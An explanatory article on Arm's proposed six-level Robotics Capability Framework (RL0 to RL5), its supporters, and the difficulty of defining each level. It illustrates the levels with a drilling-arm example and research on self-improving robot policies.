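# Arm's six-level scale of robot capability (RL0 to RL5)

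## What Arm announced and why

On 8 September 2026, at its Arm Everywhere conference in Shanghai, the British chip designer Arm proposed the Robotics Capability Framework, a scale for describing how sophisticated a robot's behavior is. The scale's six levels run from RL0, for robots that only react, to RL5, for robots that improve themselves. Along with assigning a level, the framework describes the robot's separate abilities. It is not a standard, and Arm has invited the rest of the industry to help revise it.

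Arm designs processors that other companies license and build into their own chips, and it has recently begun selling chips under its own name. It does not build finished robots. In January 2026 the company set up a separate unit for physical AI, the industry's name for AI that senses and acts through machines such as robots and vehicles. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Arm put robotics and cars in one unit because they rely on similar sensors and face similar power limits and safety concerns.

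Drew Henry, the head of that unit, announced the framework in *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase*, along with a partner program called Arm Total Design for Physical AI. Richard Grisenthwaite, Arm's chief architect, argued for the framework in a manifesto, most of which appears in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework*. Arm's overview of the day's many announcements, *The agentic era needs a computing platform everywhere*, gives the framework only one sentence and a link, between a new processor platform for phones and a new design for server chips.

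### Six levels and a profile

Grisenthwaite lists the six kinds of behavior in rising order. The short explanations here are plain readings of the names and not Arm's definitions:

- RL0, reactive: the robot responds to what it senses by fixed rules.
- RL1, deliberative: it plans before it acts.
- RL2, adaptive: it adjusts when conditions change.
- RL3, contextual: it takes the wider situation into account, including the people nearby.
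- RL4, cognitive: it reasons its way through problems.
- RL5, self-improving: it gets better at its work through its own experience.

The other half of the framework is a capability profile, which describes a robot area by area instead of by one number. Grisenthwaite names a dozen areas, including perception, manipulation, security and the management of a robot over its working life. He wants the two halves used together so that nobody can reduce a robot's intelligence to "a single marketing label". He also says that a higher level is not always better. A fixed industrial machine may be most valuable when it is predictable and tightly bounded, and a fleet spread over several sites may need good control of software updates more than it needs clever individual robots.

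### Sophistication and autonomy

The levels rank robots by how sophisticated their behavior is, such as whether they react, plan or adapt. This is different from autonomy, which is how much a robot does without a person. A robot can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a machine that follows fixed rules inside a fenced cell may run all night unattended, while a far more sophisticated robot on a hospital ward may have to wait for a nurse to approve each move.

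Arm does not always distinguish between them. On its page about the framework, *Why robotics innovation needs a shared foundation*, it describes "six levels of sophistication". According to the caption under the graphic in Henry's announcement, the framework maps "stages of autonomy".

The confusion is older than Arm's proposal. The *Vienna cognitive autonomy report 2016* counted more than twenty distinguishable types of autonomy, including adjustable, shared, sliding, social and energy autonomy. In July 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* proposed sorting robots by form factor and level of autonomy, and compared form factor to the robot's body and autonomy to its brain. That comparison brings "autonomy" close to what Arm means by sophistication, so a reader who moves between the two schemes could easily mistake one for the other.

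Three more terms recur throughout the manifesto. The operating context is the robot's task, the place where it works and the people around it. The supervision model covers who watches the robot, how closely, and who steps in when it fails. Assurance means the evidence and checks that justify trusting a robot in a given use. Grisenthwaite wants the framework to give people a common way to describe all three, along with capability.

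He wants the scale to leave out how a robot works inside. Roboticists use the word "policy" for the program or trained model that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Arm calls the scale "architecture-agnostic", so a robot with a hand-written policy and one with a policy learned from millions of examples could in principle get the same description if they behave alike.

### The manifesto's case

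Grisenthwaite sees robots growing in number and, as AI, sensors and software improve, in what they can perceive and do. He cites the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which counts more than 4.28 million industrial robots at work in factories, with over half a million new installations a year for three years running. He argues that the growth in capability is what makes a shared vocabulary urgent, because the words vendors use to describe capability have no fixed meaning.

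His examples are three words from the sales literature. One company's "autonomous" robot may need continuous supervision by a person, while another company uses the word for a machine that works on its own within a bounded area. "AI-enabled" may refer to a model that only recognizes objects, or to a system that plans, learns or reasons more broadly. "Collaborative" may describe a safety-rated industrial arm, a mobile robot that drives near workers, or a service robot that deals with the public.

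Grisenthwaite thinks this problem with terminology matters because so much business depends on the terms. Buyers find it harder to write requirements and compare systems. Integrators, the firms that fit robots into a customer's site, find it harder to plan, and safety reviewers find it harder to frame their reviews. Regulators have trouble referring to a capability without seeming to endorse one vendor's technology. Investors cannot easily tell how mature a product is. In GamesBeat's text, Grisenthwaite also calls insurability a fourth pillar of market confidence, alongside procurement, integration and regulation.

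He also argues that although the robotics market will keep changing for years, the language it settles on now may influence how people buy, insure, regulate and invest in robots for decades. Without shared terms, he warns, "fragmented definitions may harden into market structure". The worry is reasonable, but it applies to any vocabulary adopted early, including one from a chip company like Arm.

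Arm points to the precedent of the SAE levels, which gave the car industry a common vocabulary for driving automation. Grisenthwaite concedes that robots are a harder case because they have no single dominant setting comparable to the road. A robot may inspect, assemble, deliver or assist, and it may work among trained operators, patients or passers-by, so the same claim about capability can carry quite different risks.

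The manifesto itself gives little evidence for all this. Grisenthwaite names no vendor whose claims misled a customer and doesn't estimate what the confusion costs. The better testimony comes from people who have to work with such claims. Jan Schneider-Kraus, head of engineering at Bosch Robotics, says on Arm's page that people often use the same words for a robot that succeeds in a demo as for one in daily factory use. He adds that before Bosch can scope a project, it has to work out what a capability claim means for safety, integration and service on that site. Philip Vidal of STRADVISION, which makes perception software for vehicles, describes engineers restating the same capability for one development program after another.

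Dermot O'Driscoll, an Arm vice president for physical AI, told the Chinese business reporter Li that robot companies often say they have trouble deploying their robots because they cannot clearly state the limits of what the robots can do (李, 2026, *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架*).

All of these people support the framework or work for Arm. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center does neither, and it led the drafting of a Chinese grading standard in 2025. It told Li much the same thing, that companies throughout the supply chain urgently need a shared understanding of what a robot can do, under what conditions, and how to verify that it is safe and reliable. The center has its own standards to promote, but agreement from a possible rival makes it less likely that Arm invented the problem to suit itself.

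The manifesto's own examples give reason to doubt that six levels would solve the problem. The two "autonomous" robots differ in how much supervision they need and how bounded their surroundings are, and the three "collaborative" machines differ mostly in who stands next to them. A level of sophistication doesn't specify the supervision model or the operating context. "AI-enabled" is the only one of these terms that a ranking of behavior could more or less directly replace. An "RL3" alone on a data sheet would therefore leave much of the confusion in place, and readers would also need the profile and a description of the setting. Grisenthwaite appears to accept this, since he says the value of a common framework is that it makes claims meaningful for a specific use, environment and supervision model.

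### Six guiding principles

The manifesto also sets out six principles, which Grisenthwaite offers for discussion:

- Build trust through clarity, by describing capabilities consistently and in terms that make sense for the setting.
- Describe capability and not implementation: what a robot can do, under what conditions and with what supervision.
- Preserve innovation, so that vendors can still compete on their models, software, safety approaches and efficiency.
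- Reflect the diversity of robotics, from factories to farms and hospitals, without assuming one type of body or workplace.
- Evolve with the industry, while staying stable enough for people to rely on.
- Build together, with companies, universities and standards organizations all contributing.

Most of these are easy to agree with, but the fifth could make robots' ratings hard to compare. If Arm and its partners redefine a level as the technology changes, a robot that qualified under one edition may not qualify under the next, and a buyer comparing two data sheets would need to know which edition each maker used. Software and technical standards handle this with version numbers and dates, but makers will tend to leave those off a short label like "RL3" in a sales brochure.

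### A starting point, without certification

Henry calls the framework "a starting point for a common language" and writes that it "will define levels of increasing sophistication", though the graphic on the same page already shows RL0 to RL5. Grisenthwaite says that the framework is not final and that Arm does not intend to keep the initiative to itself. Companies, researchers, regulators, insurers and others can comment or offer to take part through Arm's *Register your interest* form. O'Driscoll told Li that Arm does not aim to replace or compete with existing standards, and wants to offer a platform where the people who write them can join the discussion.

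Arm has not announced a certification for the levels, so a manufacturer that calls its robot RL3 today does so on its own authority. In GamesBeat's text, one of the people who endorsed the manifesto, Rubén Lirio, global cybersecurity director at the testing company Dekra, calls for baseline testing requirements and independent third-party certification.

Arm promises a shared foundation "without standardizing performance, architecture, or implementation". Read literally, that means two robots could share a level even if one is much slower or fails far more often. The industry analyst David Harold, in *Arm extends its AI platform across cloud, mobile, and physical AI*, places the framework at a much earlier stage than the SAE levels, and that seems right. By early December 2026, the press had reported no revised version and no new supporters.

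### Who supports the framework

More than 80 companies have joined Arm Total Design for Physical AI, a commercial partnership for building products on Arm's technology. Joining does not mean that a company backs the framework. The program extends an earlier one that began with cloud computing in 2023, according to Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design tools that belongs to both. Members work together so that customers can develop and test software before the chips exist. Synopsys, for instance, contributes virtual development kits. Arm reviews each application, selects the partners and offers them benefits that include joint marketing. The partners it publicizes include Amazon's cloud business AWS, Hugging Face, Siemens and the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

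Sixteen organizations are named in connection with the framework, compared with more than 80 for the program. Henry names nine that will help shape the framework: Anaxi Labs, ANYbotics, FMC³ Robotics, Fourier, Galbot, Gravis Robotics, Lenovo, McKinsey and Robotec.ai, "and others". Arm's framework page carries statements from fifteen supporters, including all of Henry's nine except Fourier. The other seven are Bosch Robotics, Cambridge Consultants, Cyber Risk Insights, Infineon, PSYONIC, QNX and STRADVISION.

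PSYONIC, which makes robotic hands, and the software firm QNX are program members that also gave statements supporting the framework. STRADVISION joined both efforts at the same time, according to its press release in Pipeline, *STRADVISION joins Arm Physical AI Ecosystem*. AWS, Hugging Face, Siemens and Unitree are listed only as program members.

Some coverage confuses the framework with the program. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026), describes the framework and then says that more than 80 companies, including AWS and Unitree, have joined "the initiative", before giving a separate list for the classification. The confusion is understandable, since Henry presents the framework as one of the program's first joint projects and STRADVISION's press release credits the program with establishing it.

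Even the fifteen who gave statements commit to rather little. Nearly all of them welcome the idea of a common language, and several companies say they look forward to contributing. None of them report having placed a robot on the scale. No public regulator or standards body is among them, and the only one from the insurance side is Peter Armstrong of Cyber Risk Insights.

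## The levels from RL0 to RL4

Arm defines the six levels in a graphic and a downloadable document, while the manifesto gives only their names. The graphic's text description in Henry's announcement mentions rising levels of "behavior, outcomes and capabilities". Roboticists already use most of the names, some of them for particular ways of controlling a machine. The explanations below follow that usage, so Arm's own boundaries between levels may differ somewhat.

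The levels are easier to compare using one example job, in which a robot arm stands between a bin of metal parts and a drilling machine. The arm picks a part from the bin, puts it in the machine's clamp with the notched end first, waits for the drill to finish, and moves the part to a tray. The arm is a single chain of joints, which the Foundation for American Innovation calls the most common and versatile design for handling objects. The arm, gripper and camera stay the same at every level, and only the policy changes.

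In what follows, a robot copes with a change if it can still finish the job properly without anyone reprogramming it. Stopping safely and waiting for help doesn't count as coping, although it is often the right thing to do.

### RL0: reactive

An RL0 robot maps its sensor readings directly to an action. For example, an engineer might write a rule that the arm runs its loading motion if there is a part in the bin and the clamp is empty. Roboticists write this as a = π(o), where the policy π turns the current observation o into an action a. The robot does not predict the results of its actions or keep a model of its surroundings.

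Most factory jobs also need some memory, because the same observation can require different actions at different times. For example, when the arm is above the clamp and the drill is still, the arm may be there to load a part or to collect one. Engineers usually solve this with a state machine, a list of stages with rules for moving between them. The drilling job might have five stages: wait, pick, load, drill and unload. At each stage, the robot responds only to the few signals that matter. It can carry out a long and intricate cycle this way, but an engineer has chosen every response in advance.

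Spider's Web illustrates RL0 with a similar machine, an arm that makes a programmed movement whenever a sensor detects a part. It notes that an RL0 robot can be very fast, extremely precise and equipped with excellent sensors.

If a part lies at an angle in the bin, an arm that always closes its gripper in the same direction will miss it or grip it badly. If the camera's software measures the angle, one more rule can turn the gripper to match, and the robot is still at RL0 because its policy only links an observation to an action. Reactive robots can handle a lot of variety this way, as long as an engineer foresaw it. They fail when no rule fits the situation, or when the right action depends on what has to happen several steps later.

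### RL1: deliberative

A part that lies the wrong way round may take several steps to load. Suppose the gripper can reach only the notched end, which has to go into the clamp first. The robot must pick the part up, lay it on the bench, grip the plain end and then load it. Laying the part on the bench brings it no closer to the clamp, so a policy that evaluates one action at a time has no basis for choosing that step unless an engineer wrote a rule for this case.

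A deliberative robot finds the sequence by planning before its arm moves. It has a world model, which describes the objects around it and what each action would do to them. For example, the robot can load a part only if the gripper holds it by its plain end and the clamp is empty, and loading leaves the clamp full. Starting from the current state s, the planner uses the model to predict the next state, s′ = f(s, a), for each possible action a. It does the same from each predicted state until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. If several sequences work, it chooses the best by some measure, such as the least time.

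The number of possible sequences grows very quickly. The arm could empty a bin of eight parts in 40,320 different orders, even before the planner considers different grips and paths. Planners therefore estimate how far each predicted state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first. Much of this method goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Its researchers developed a search method called A* and a way of describing actions by their requirements and effects, and many planners still use descendants of both.

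Spider's Web reads Arm's RL1 in much the same way, as a machine that uses the information available and a plan before it acts.

A plan depends on how accurately the robot models its surroundings. If a worker pushes the bin half a meter away after the robot has made its plan, an arm that simply carries out the plan will reach into empty space.

### RL2: adaptive

An adaptive robot keeps checking its results while it works and changes what it does when they differ from what the policy predicted. Engineers commonly do this in two ways.

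One is to let the robot adjust numbers inside its policy. Suppose wear in the gripper makes the arm land 2 millimeters to the left of each part. After every pick, the camera measures the error and the controller adds half of it to a stored correction, so the error shrinks to 1 millimeter, then 0.5, then 0.25. Adding a very small fraction of the error would make the correction slow, while adding more than twice the error would make each miss larger than the last. Control engineers have worked on methods of this kind since the 1950s, when they wanted autopilots that could handle the way an aircraft's behavior changes with speed.

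The other is replanning, which deals with the moved bin. When the camera shows no bin where the world model places it, the robot looks for the bin elsewhere in the image, corrects the model and plans a new path from the arm's current position. The goal stays the same and nobody has to step in. Some robots replan many times a second whether or not anything has gone wrong, because that can be simpler than deciding when a plan has failed.

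RL2 robots struggle with events whose importance doesn't show in the positions of objects. If a worker walks up to the drilling machine, an adaptive robot can treat the worker as an obstacle and wait or move around them. But if the worker has come to brush metal shavings out of the machine and leaves the arm's path clear, nothing in the policy prevents the robot from loading the next part and starting the drill.

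In a real factory, separate safety equipment rather than the policy should protect the worker, whatever the robot's level. One example is a light curtain, which stops the machine when anything crosses its beams. A light curtain is purely reactive, and engineers like this because they can thoroughly check a simple fixed rule. Even an RL0 robot can therefore handle the visit safely behind a light curtain, but it will stand idle until the worker leaves.

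### RL3: contextual

A contextual robot uses the wider situation to choose between actions that are all physically possible. Besides the positions of objects, it takes into account who is nearby, what they are doing, what the other machines are doing and which rules apply on the site. If the robot classifies the worker as cleaning the machine, it keeps the drill off, draws the arm back and meanwhile turns the parts in the bin the right way round. If the worker is only walking past, it slows down and carries on loading.

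A planner can do some of this with a small change. Instead of minimizing time alone, it can minimize time + w × closeness to people, where the weight w depends on the situation. In an empty building at night, w can be zero. With a trainee at the next bench, it should be high enough that the robot will take a much slower path to avoid the trainee. Recognizing the situation is harder than the arithmetic, and robots now mostly do it with trained models that label people and their activities in camera images.

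The manifesto in GamesBeat comes closest to describing RL3 when Grisenthwaite discusses robots that work near people in changing surroundings. He says these robots may need stronger contextual awareness, richer interaction and more sophisticated fallback behavior (what a robot does when it cannot carry on as intended).

Such a robot can fail by misreading the scene. For example, a worker leaning on the machine to answer a message may look much like one inspecting it. The robot also can't act on an instruction that doesn't match any of the goals in its software.

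### RL4: cognitive

Suppose the shift manager tells the robot to do the urgent ones before the truck comes, and to leave out anything that looks off. No part is labelled "urgent", so the robot has to find out which order the truck will collect, match that order to the parts in the bin, estimate whether there is enough time, and decide what kind of damage the manager would care about. If two trucks are due, it should probably ask which one the manager meant. A cognitive robot, in the usual sense of the word, can turn an unfamiliar or incomplete goal into one it can act on.

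Researchers once tried to give robots this ability through hand-written facts and logical rules, which rarely covered enough of everyday life. Many now use models trained on large amounts of text and images. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, such as a list of steps for other software to carry out. A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly. Geekweek's *Roboty zyskują intuicję dzięki AI. Nie trzeba im już wszystkiego tłumaczyć* describes a system called FLEX, which uses GPT models to infer what people want when they give commands in everyday language.

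Le Fil Robotique's *Apprentissage robotique en contexte avec des agents VLM* (2026) summarizes GPT-Policy, a system that combines these pieces. One component records the visual changes that matter to the task. A general-purpose vision-language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, then proposes an action, and a controller with fixed constraints checks the proposal, carries it out and reports the result. On a real robot, videos of people doing the task raised the success rate, even without labels for the matching robot movements. In the drilling job, the model might identify the parts the manager meant, while the controller would block any movement of the arm into the machine.

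In *ARC*, an anonymous team measured how much explicit reasoning can help. The team automatically labeled existing recordings of robot demonstrations with short explanations of why the next action was appropriate and what it should achieve, then used the labeled recordings to train two existing robot models further. On a set of tasks that depend heavily on reasoning, one model's success rate rose from 11% to 61%. In tests on real robots, the other model, π0.5, rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. The gains were smaller on a broader benchmark, RoboLab-120, where the models improved by 12 and 17 percentage points and still failed more than half the time.

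A robot that reasons well may still handle objects badly. In November 2026 a new test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public with ten scenes from real workplaces. Two of the strongest general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). A robot might therefore understand the shift manager's order and still drop the part. Federico Pecora, a robotics research lead at Arm, writes in *The missing science of robotic systems* that capability in robotics depends on more than the model's performance. This suggests that an RL4 label should apply to a complete robot at work and not to the model inside it.

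RL4 robots can also fail by misinterpreting an order, which simpler robots can't do. An RL0 robot, for example, doesn't interpret orders. A cognitive robot may act on a plausible but wrong interpretation and load the wrong batch without any handling mistakes, so nobody has a reason to check until the truck has left.

The upper end of RL4 is also hard to define. The journalist Monika Wojciechowska (2026) reports in *Rewolucja w robotyce?* that GEN-1.5, a robot model from Generalist AI, watches one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and attempts the new task straight away, without retraining. That seems closer to RL4 than to RL5, because the robot uses an example to deal with an unfamiliar task while its underlying model stays the same. A vendor could still describe this as learning from experience without being entirely wrong.

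### Why a higher level may be worse

An RL0 robot can outperform an RL4 robot at the same job because the RL0 robot makes the same movement every time and doesn't have to search for a plan or wait for a large model to respond.

Suppose the RL0 arm loads a part every 6 seconds, and the RL4 arm takes 8 because it interprets the scene first. If every part arrives aligned, the RL0 arm loads 600 parts an hour and the RL4 arm 450. But suppose some parts arrive in a position for which the RL0 arm has no rule, and a worker needs a minute to sort out each one. With one such part in 200, the RL0 arm loads about 571 an hour, and with one in 10, it loads 300. The two arms load parts at the same rate when one part in 30 is out of position, if the RL4 arm can handle all of them. These figures are made up, but a buyer could do the same calculation with real ones, and the result would depend mostly on how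 often parts arrive out of position.

The comparison leaves out two drawbacks of the more sophisticated robot. Arm acknowledges in its article about Pecora's paper that every new AI capability puts more pressure on computing, power, cost and safety. The robot's behavior is also harder to predict, because an engineer can list every response of a small state machine but not of a large trained model.

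*Physical AI 开始建立“能力语言”* (2026), from the Chinese trade magazine 电子产品世界, recommends starting with what the robot has to do. It says a sorting robot at a fixed station clearly has different needs from one that carries out many steps in complicated surroundings. It recommends judging a robot's maturity first by the limits of its task, its success rate and how often a person has to take over, along with safety, energy use and maintenance. None of these measures improves automatically as the level rises.

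### Do the names describe behavior or design?

Arm calls its scale architecture-agnostic, but "reactive" and "deliberative" are old names for ways of building robot controllers, and both words are hard to explain without mentioning rules or planners. If the levels refer to designs, two robots that behave alike could have different levels.

The names became well known through a dispute in the 1980s. Shakey and its successors sensed their surroundings, built a model, made a plan, and then acted. In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed stacking simple behaviors instead, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the next made it explore. Higher layers could override lower ones, and the lower ones kept working if a higher one failed. A robot built this way could dodge a passing person without first updating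 a map, as a planning robot might have to.

Roboticists soon combined the two approaches. By the 1990s many robots had a fast reactive layer at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a middle layer that turned the plan into a sequence of simple behaviors. In these hybrid designs, "reactive" and "deliberative" refer to different parts of one robot. GPT-Policy divides the work similarly, in that a model proposes actions and a constrained controller carries them out.

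Today's designs are even harder to sort by these names. *具身智能机器人技术演进与未来展望* lists three main approaches. Some developers train a single model to turn sensor data into movements, some build systems in layers, and some base the robot on a learned model of how the world changes. A robot built in any of these ways could in principle fit several of Arm's levels.

Ranking robots by design could go badly wrong in at least two cases. First, an arm with no world model can cope with the moved bin if a camera constantly tracks the bin's position and a rule steers the gripper toward it. This arm is reactive by design, but it succeeds where a robot that plans once and then acts would fail. Second, a vision-language-action model in its simplest form takes the current image and an instruction and outputs the next movement. It has no explicit world model and does not search for a plan, so a strict engineer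 could call it reactive and put it at RL0. But it may handle rotated parts, a moved bin and a loosely worded order, even though no one wrote rules for them.

The *ARC* results also count against ranking robots by their design. The team did not change the architecture of either model, yet one model's success rate in real-robot trials rose from 10% to 90%. A buyer who knew only the architecture could not have told the two versions apart. Arm's principle of describing capability is therefore a good one, but it is an open question whether its level names follow it.

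They probably can, if each level refers to the changes a robot handles. The table below lists the control method each name suggests and an outward sign that doesn't depend on that method. The signs are one possible reading of the names and don't come from Arm.

| Level | Method the name suggests | Possible outward sign |
|---|---|---|
| RL0, reactive | Fixed rules or a state machine | Gives the same response to the same sensor readings at the same stage of the job |
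| RL1, deliberative | World model and search | Finds a new order of steps when someone changes the goal or layout before it starts |
| RL2, adaptive | Adjusting parameters or replanning | Still reaches its goal when conditions change partway through |
| RL3, contextual | Recognizing people and situations | Acts differently when the task is the same but the people or circumstances differ |
| RL4, cognitive | Reasoning, often with language models | Turns an unfamiliar or vague goal into sensible actions, or asks a useful question |

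A robot's behavior never proves how it works. If engineers know every situation the robot will face, they can write a rule for each one, and the result will look exactly like planning. But covering every order in which the arm might empty a bin of eight parts would take tens of thousands of rules, and engineers cannot write rules for situations that a customer invents later. If a robot keeps coping with such new situations, the customer has the benefit of planning and little reason to care whether the robot actually plans.

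Other schemes already define their levels by outward performance. *Levels of Autonomy for Robots* ranks robots by how long they work between human interventions, from five minutes at level 1 to three days at level 4. The OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes levels of AI capability by comparing them with human skills, and treats manipulation and robotic intelligence as separate areas. An outward definition still has to measure the right thing, and time between interventions measures autonomy rather than sophistication.

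*Robotic capabilities framework* (Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2025), an academic project with almost the same name as Arm's, also leaves out robots' internal workings. It offers a vocabulary of high-level capabilities to help people decide which parts of a task to give a robot and which to leave to a person. The researchers tried it with roboticists, who used it to describe robots already on sale, and with students working on robotics projects. These trials suggest that people can discuss robots usefully without referring to their software, at least when they don't also have to rank the robots.

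### Where RL2, RL3 and RL4 run together

Even when the levels are defined by outward behavior, RL2, RL3 and RL4 are hard to tell apart. A robot's response to a worker walking up to the drilling machine could fit any of them. The conditions have changed, which sounds like RL2, but the change involves a person, which sounds like RL3. If the robot has to work out what the worker is trying to do, it is inferring someone's intentions, much as it would with an ambiguous order at RL4.

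A simple rule could also let an RL0 arm pass the outward test for RL3 in the table. If an engineer programmed the arm to move at half speed whenever a sensor detected someone within two meters, it would act differently depending on who was around. To exclude it, a definition would have to require a robot to distinguish a range of situations, such as someone cleaning, inspecting or walking past. Any minimum number of situations would be somewhat arbitrary, but without one almost any robot with a proximity sensor could qualify as contextual.

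Arm wants to keep the levels distinct, but its own writing mixes them. *The evolution of physical AI*, an earlier article on Arm's news site, says that AI lets machines "grasp context, and adjust their behavior within milliseconds", which covers RL3 and RL2 in one phrase. It also contrasts decisions based on real-time conditions with fixed sequences. That contrast separates a robot that uses its sensors from one that plays back a recording, but even an RL0 robot responds to real-time conditions. A separate Arm page says humanoids must understand human intent and adapt in real time. Nobody should expect promotional texts like these to define terms, but they show how easily the terms get mixed.

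Product descriptions also blur the levels. In July 2026, Wojciechowska reported in *Rewolucja w autonomii robotów humanoidalnych. AI osiąga 90% skuteczności w złożonych misjach* that Flexion Robotics' Reflect v1.0 enables humanoid robots to carry out complex tasks with many steps, adapt to unforeseen situations and move freely in human surroundings. Going by the level names alone, that description could fit RL1, RL2 and RL3 at once. The reported 90% success rate in complex missions doesn't show which level applies, since little may have changed during the missions or people may have kept getting in the way.

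Grisenthwaite himself lists "adaptive", "contextual" and "self-improving", all names of levels on Arm's scale, among the words that lack a consistent meaning across the industry. Familiar words make the scale easier to learn, but readers will assume the old meanings unless the definitions are strict. "Cognitive" may be a poor fit for a different reason, since customers may not think in such terms. The European project behind the *Vienna cognitive autonomy report 2016* investigated whether users and developers find it more natural to describe their needs in terms of autonomous systems than cognitive ones.

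Some of the blur between levels may be unavoidable. In a Robohub essay, a roboticist who tried to classify a modern robot's skills reported difficulty finding a single "correct" taxonomy. But Arm could sharpen the boundaries by defining each level with pairs of situations that differ in only one respect. The pair separating RL3 from RL2 would keep the bin and the parts in place but change the person beside them from a passer-by to a cleaner. The pair for RL4 would change only the instruction, making it less precise. *ARC* reports RoboLab-120 results similarly, with vague, default and specific versions of the instructions.

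Pairs like these would make it clearer which ability a robot has shown, but they wouldn't guarantee that it has the abilities of the levels below. A robot might work out what the shift manager meant by "urgent" and still reach into empty space after someone moves the bin. It isn't obvious which level that robot should get.

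## RL5 and robots that improve themselves

RL5 describes how a robot changes over time, while the lower levels describe what it can do at a given time. A single demonstration therefore can't show that a robot has reached RL5. Spider's Web describes an RL5 robot as a machine that improves its own strategies as it gains experience. Arm's public texts are briefer. Henry mentions only "self-improving systems", and the manifesto in GamesBeat ends its list of levels with "self-improving intelligence".

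In the drilling job, an RL5 arm might drop one part in 20 during its first week and one in 200 by its tenth, without an engineer reprogramming it. It might learn that oily parts need a firmer grip, or that it can save time by turning parts the right way round while the drill runs.

### What Arm leaves open

Arm's texts don't specify what counts as "improving strategies", and the phrase could cover almost any change. Even the RL2 arm that corrects for a worn gripper gets better at its job for a few picks. One natural criterion, though not one Arm gives, is that an RL5 arm would have to find changes that nobody had prepared for it. The RL2 arm only adjusts a number that an engineer gave it.

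They also don't specify who approves a change. One robot might rewrite its grip routine overnight and start using it at once, while another sends the new routine to an engineer and waits for approval. Both learn from experience, but a safety reviewer would treat them very differently.

It is also unclear whether an improvement has to carry over to other work. A robot arm that has practiced loading one kind of part may be no better at loading the next, and a buyer who often changes products would care more about whether the improvement carries over than about the improvement on the first part.

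Many robots learn through practice in a laboratory and then stop learning before delivery. If that learning qualifies a robot for RL5, the level describes how a manufacturer made the robot, which conflicts with Arm's principle of describing capability and not implementation. The manifesto also lists learning as one area of the capability profile. A robot could presumably have a strong entry for learning and still sit at a low level, but the manifesto doesn't explain how the entry relates to the level.

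Two readings of RL5 are useful for comparing real systems, though neither comes from Arm. On the loose reading, a system qualifies if its own attempts, real or simulated, lead to a lasting improvement. On the strict reading, the robot must also keep improving in ordinary use after delivery, without people choosing the fixes or tidying up between attempts. Some of that improvement must also carry over to tasks it hasn't practiced.

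### Practicing in an imagined world

Most learned policies are neural networks, whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers often set the weights by training the network to imitate people's demonstrations. This works until the robot drifts slightly from anything the demonstrators did. It then has no example of how to recover, and small errors build up.

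Reinforcement learning adds practice. The robot tries something, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. This is slow on a real robot because attempts happen one after another and someone usually has to put the objects back each time.

*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by moving the practice into a learned world model. The researchers started from π0.5, one of the two models in the *ARC* tests, and built the world model from two parts. A video generator predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a short series of movements, and a value model estimates from each predicted picture how far the task has progressed. They first trained the value model on recordings, so that a picture from halfway through a task scored about 0.5. These scores changed too smoothly to register small mistakes, so they trained the model further on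 successful and failed attempts.

Each round of practice has five steps:

1. The system takes a real camera picture from the stored recordings.
2. The policy proposes a short series of movements.
3. The video generator predicts the pictures that would follow.
4. The value model scores them, and the system subtracts the score of the starting picture from their average. Researchers call the result the advantage, A.
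5. Training teaches the policy to link those movements to that advantage.

Suppose the starting picture scores 0.40 and the three predicted pictures score 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. Their average is 0.45, so A = 0.05 and the movements helped. If the robot fumbles and the scores fall to 0.38, 0.30 and 0.22, then A = −0.10. The policy learns from both cases which movements go with which result, and it can then produce movements that go with a high advantage. The system continues from an imagined picture at most twice, since generated video becomes less reliable the further it runs. The robot doesn't need the world model once training ends.

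Yang and colleagues tested the policy on a two-armed robot. It sorted bricks from a moving conveyor correctly in 85% of attempts, packed a backpack in 85% and closed a box in 95%. The version of π0.5 trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 35%, 30% and 35% of attempts, respectively. RECAP, which learns from recorded attempts but not imagined ones, succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60%.

All the success rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per task. If so, 17 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between roughly 62% and 97%, and 7 in 20 with a rate between roughly 15% and 59%. The improvement over imitation alone is therefore unlikely to be luck, but its exact size is uncertain.

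People still demonstrated the tasks, ran the robot to collect successes and failures, and corrected it during some attempts. The general video model took about a week to train on 16 high-end processors, and adapting it to the tasks took about three more days on eight. A robot left alone in a factory couldn't improve this way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can predict physically impossible events in rare situations, so a robot could practice for something that never happens.

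### Practicing on real robots

A team then mostly at Google DeepMind kept the practice on real hardware and automated the scoring. The team finished the project in April 2024 and published it the following year. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, first trained a model to imitate demonstrations and to estimate how many steps remained before the goal. They then used the drop in that estimate as the reward:

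reward = steps left before the action − steps left after it

If the estimate falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot earns 3 points. If the robot then drops the object and the estimate jumps to 60, it loses 23 points. When the estimate gets close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. A frozen copy of the model assigns all the points, so practice can't make the scoring more lenient.

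The robots pushed blocks around a table in response to instructions such as moving a blue moon to a red pentagon. One person watched three or four robots, put back blocks that fell off the table, shuffled the blocks if they had gone five minutes without a shuffle, and could stop an attempt that had gone badly wrong. The researchers ran the experiment three times, for about 20 hours each. The success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%, with only 3% more block-pushing episodes added to the robots' existing training data.

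The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in any of the robot demonstrations. A banana spins if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the middle or the tips.

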